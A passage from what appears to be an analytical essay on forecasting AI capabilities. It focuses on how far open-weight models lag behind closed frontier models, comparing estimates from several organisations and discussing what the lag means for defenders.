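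Researchers are still collecting candidate milestones. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what evidence would considerably change their views, and 22 of the transcripts discuss this. Coding ability came up eight times, often in terms of the length of task a model can complete on its own, such as 30 minutes, one hour or 40 hours. These milestones are easy to date, but they are points on a single rising curve, so predicting the 40-hour mark from the one-hour mark is trend extrapolation.

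Two participants named a different kind of milestone, in which AI companies keep their best models for internal use to gain a research advantage. That would make later milestones harder for outsiders to see, so the first public sign of a new capability could come well after the capability itself.

Researchers cannot yet score a canary for high-level machine intelligence as a success or a false alarm, because the later event has no agreed date. Every case is therefore censored, as most of RADCAP's newest advances were in 1972. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves fully matching observable milestones to capability thresholds for future work, and advises decision-makers not to treat indicators as automatic triggers for a response. Canaries for the harms of language models would be easier to score, because the public has used these models long enough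 for researchers to date some of the harms.

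## Can the lag behind the AI frontier be used to forecast open models?

In AI, the leader is the frontier, the best performance of any publicly released model, and the follower is the best open-weight model. The frontier model has almost always been closed, which means people can use it only through the developer's service. Safety researchers care about the lag because a developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

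An analyst can measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the same comparison gave 93 days. A forecaster needs the 64-day figure because it measures how long an open-weight model took to catch up. The 93-day figure measures how old the best open capability was on 3 December, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model is released.

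### Estimates from 3 months to 22

The research organisation Epoch AI has published many of the estimates. In 2024 it compared models task by task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Since 2025 Epoch AI has mostly used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. For hacking skills it has a separate version of the index, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used to measure the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

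Others have worked from published scores. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to data from METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete.

| Date | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Separate tasks | 5 to 22 | Epoch AI, as reported in *Beyond the Binary* |
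| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | Hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Most of the drop from 5–22 months to 3.5 probably comes from the change of test rather than from open models catching up rapidly, because the later average starts in January 2023 and so covers much of the same period as the earlier estimate. The rise from 3.5 months to 4 is also uncertain, because the 90% confidence interval around the October 2025 figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

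### Why the estimates disagree

Open models lag less on tests with public questions than on tests with private ones. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found them 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Some of the difference may also arise because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the score.

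The lag also varies with the skill. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months before. On AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to measure every generation of models with one set of tests, because a single benchmark can become useless as models improve.

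The measured lag also depends on which frontier model is used as the starting point. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5, which Kimi had overtaken, but five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which was still ahead. Hetman described the same interpolation problem for aircraft, but it is worse here in relative terms because the choice changes the lag by over three months when the lag itself is only a few months long.

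Epoch AI re-estimates model scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as matching a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. It then measures the lag back to the last day on which the open model matched or beat the frontier by this rule. If Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six.

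The lag also depends on the end date used to measure it. Barry's figure of 6–7 months is for GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on the hacking version of the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. The estimate came out in October, six to seven months after March and April. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which would make the lag four to five months, close to AISI's result on short tasks. Hacking may therefore be less of an exception than it appears in the table.

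Censoring affects some of these figures too. For October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the lag over the levels that both kinds of model had reached, which leaves out any level that open models were still struggling towards. One such case was on record at the time. *WeirdML*, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed open models taking more than a year to match GPT-4. They had still not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

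### Eight points behind, but how many months?

In May 2026 the average gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model was 8 ECI points. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap should correspond to a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months over the same period.

Most of the difference comes from the rule about statistical ties, since the strict rule gives six months. The rest is probably because the frontier moves in jumps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap therefore grew in one day by as much as the frontier usually gains in four months, while the lag of the best open-weight model did not change. Dividing the gap by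 an average rate of progress gives a sensible lag only when progress is smooth.

GLM-5.2 shows how much the two measures can differ. It was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks, but two closed models had made unusually large advances in hacking during those months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

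Gaps are also hard to compare over time because the scale changes. In its October 2025 data, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 at about 144 and GPT-5 at 148 to 150, depending on the setting. In the May 2026 data, o3 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150, although neither model had changed. A change in the average gap from 7 points to 8 is smaller than the revision to o3's score.

### When will an open-weight model match Claude Fable 5.2?

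Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI on 9 November 2026. If open-weight models trail by Epoch AI's lag of four months, one will match that score in March 2027. A lag of seven months gives June, and one of ten months gives September. Only the four-month lag comes from the ECI. The seven-month lag comes from hacking tests and the ten-month lag from private benchmarks, so the later dates show how much the forecast depends on the lag chosen and are not predictions of an ECI score.

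The natural baseline for a lag-based forecast is the open models' own trend. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a rise of about 14 points a year. At that rate, an open-weight model would reach 174 in late November 2027, eight months later than the forecast based on the four-month lag.

The two forecasts differ because the frontier has recently sped up. It stood at about 159 in late April 2026 and gained nearly 15 points in the next six and a half months, almost twice its usual rate. Unlike the extrapolation, the lead-lag forecast assumes that open developers will repeat this speedup, which makes 2027 an unusually good test of the method.

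Some evidence suggests that open developers can follow a sudden advance by closed models. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Four months later GLM-5.3 came within two points of GPT-5.5 and five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. On the ECI, which measures general capability, Mozilla put the gap at five points on 1 September, down from the average of eight in the spring.

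Even on the longest of these lags, the forecast can reach no further than September 2027.

### What could break the relation

The time lag between military and civil aircraft changed when airlines no longer wanted the same things as air forces. Several causes could change the lag between frontier and open AI models faster.

Closed developers may keep their best models to themselves. The measured lag starts at public release, so it excludes any earlier private use. Google gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October. A two-week delay hardly matters, but if companies held models back for six months, the measured lag could fall to zero without open developers getting any faster. The forecast for open models would also fail, because the public record of closed models would no longer show what was possible.

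Withholding might also slow the open developers, because they often train their models on the outputs of closed ones, a practice called distillation. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks distillation probably explains much of their ability to keep up. Distillation is the closest AI equivalent of the shared engine cores that made some aviation lags so regular, since it gives the follower something to copy and a reason to arrive soon after the leader. Lambert also expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks rather than by imitating another model.

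So far, unequal access to computing power has had a surprisingly small effect on the lag, even though it should put open models further behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where developers make most of the leading open-weight models. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power behind GPT-5, and the model came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. The computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative because OpenAI has not published one. Distillation and shared research may explain the small effect, but neither guarantees that developers can keep overcoming a tenfold disadvantage as training costs rise.

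The forecast's least reliable assumption is probably that companies will keep publishing weights. A handful of companies make that decision, and they can change their minds. Meta's Llama models once led the open field, but in April 2026 Meta offered its new Muse Spark only as a service. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety and security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

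In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, had a lag of 175 days, compared with 64 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This suggests that if Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights, the lag would have nearly tripled without any change in what developers knew how to build.

### How earlier forecasts of the lag turned out

Forecasters have mostly gone wrong by expecting the lag to vanish. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in 2024 Epoch AI expected it to close rapidly. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026, but the expectation fit *WeirdML* poorly in 2025. Nobody can properly score the expectation, because it came without a date or a named test.

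A forecast from June 2026 was much easier to check. In *Prediction*, a post for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) extended a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka compared the leading models on a related Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and the lag was 93 days. A forecast that the lag would stay at June's 3.4 months would have been right to within a couple of weeks.

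Dborin did not take the date very seriously. The same post repeats the exercise on 18 benchmarks and finds an average lag of just under five months, almost flat for the whole period. The headline trend came largely from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. In those figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. With a starting lag of 4.4 months, the drift formula for exponential growth predicts that open models will catch up after about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. If the open models' doubling time were really 4.5 months, they would catch up nine months later, so the predicted date is too sensitive to small errors to be worth planning around.

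In February 2026, Lambert instead forecast that the lag would most likely stay between six and nine months. That range has been longer than the lag on the general public indices, but about right for Barry's estimate of the lag in hacking. Lambert believed that the public indices made open models look better than they were, so later results on those indices don't settle whether the forecast was right.

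The record is short, but it favours assuming that the lag will stay near its recent value rather than continue its trend. Forecasts made this way still have a wide margin of error, since yaroslavvb found lags ranging from 2.2 to 9.8 months on a single index over about two years.

### The lag as time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight equivalent can give attackers similar abilities without the developer's safeguards. For planning, the short end of the range matters most, not the average, because a defender who expects four months and gets two is exposed, while preparing too early does little harm.

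Defenders would not know how long they have even if they could forecast the release date perfectly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the costs and benefits of releasing weights. It separates three quantities that people often confuse: the lag between releases, the time a particular group needs to get an adequate substitute, and the time until protection is in place.

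A well-funded attacker can steal a closed model, distil it or buy access through a middleman, so it may not have to wait for open weights. A small hospital may have to wait much longer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening its hosted service in July 2026, but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. Protection takes even longer, because a software fix helps only once users have installed it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that an open-weight model could exploit this delay in Firefox.

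Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish in time. Let μ be the rate at which they put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute by other routes, and τ the length of the head start in years. If both waiting times are exponentially distributed, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's main example, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers about thirteen (λ = 0.95). These values are illustrative and do not come from data. If the head start ends when an equally capable open-weight model appears, defenders have a 50% chance of finishing first with a lag of four months, 63% with seven months and 68% with ten.

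Lengthening the lag helps defenders less and less because attackers have other routes. In another of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year head start then gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and an unlimited head start barely raises that chance.
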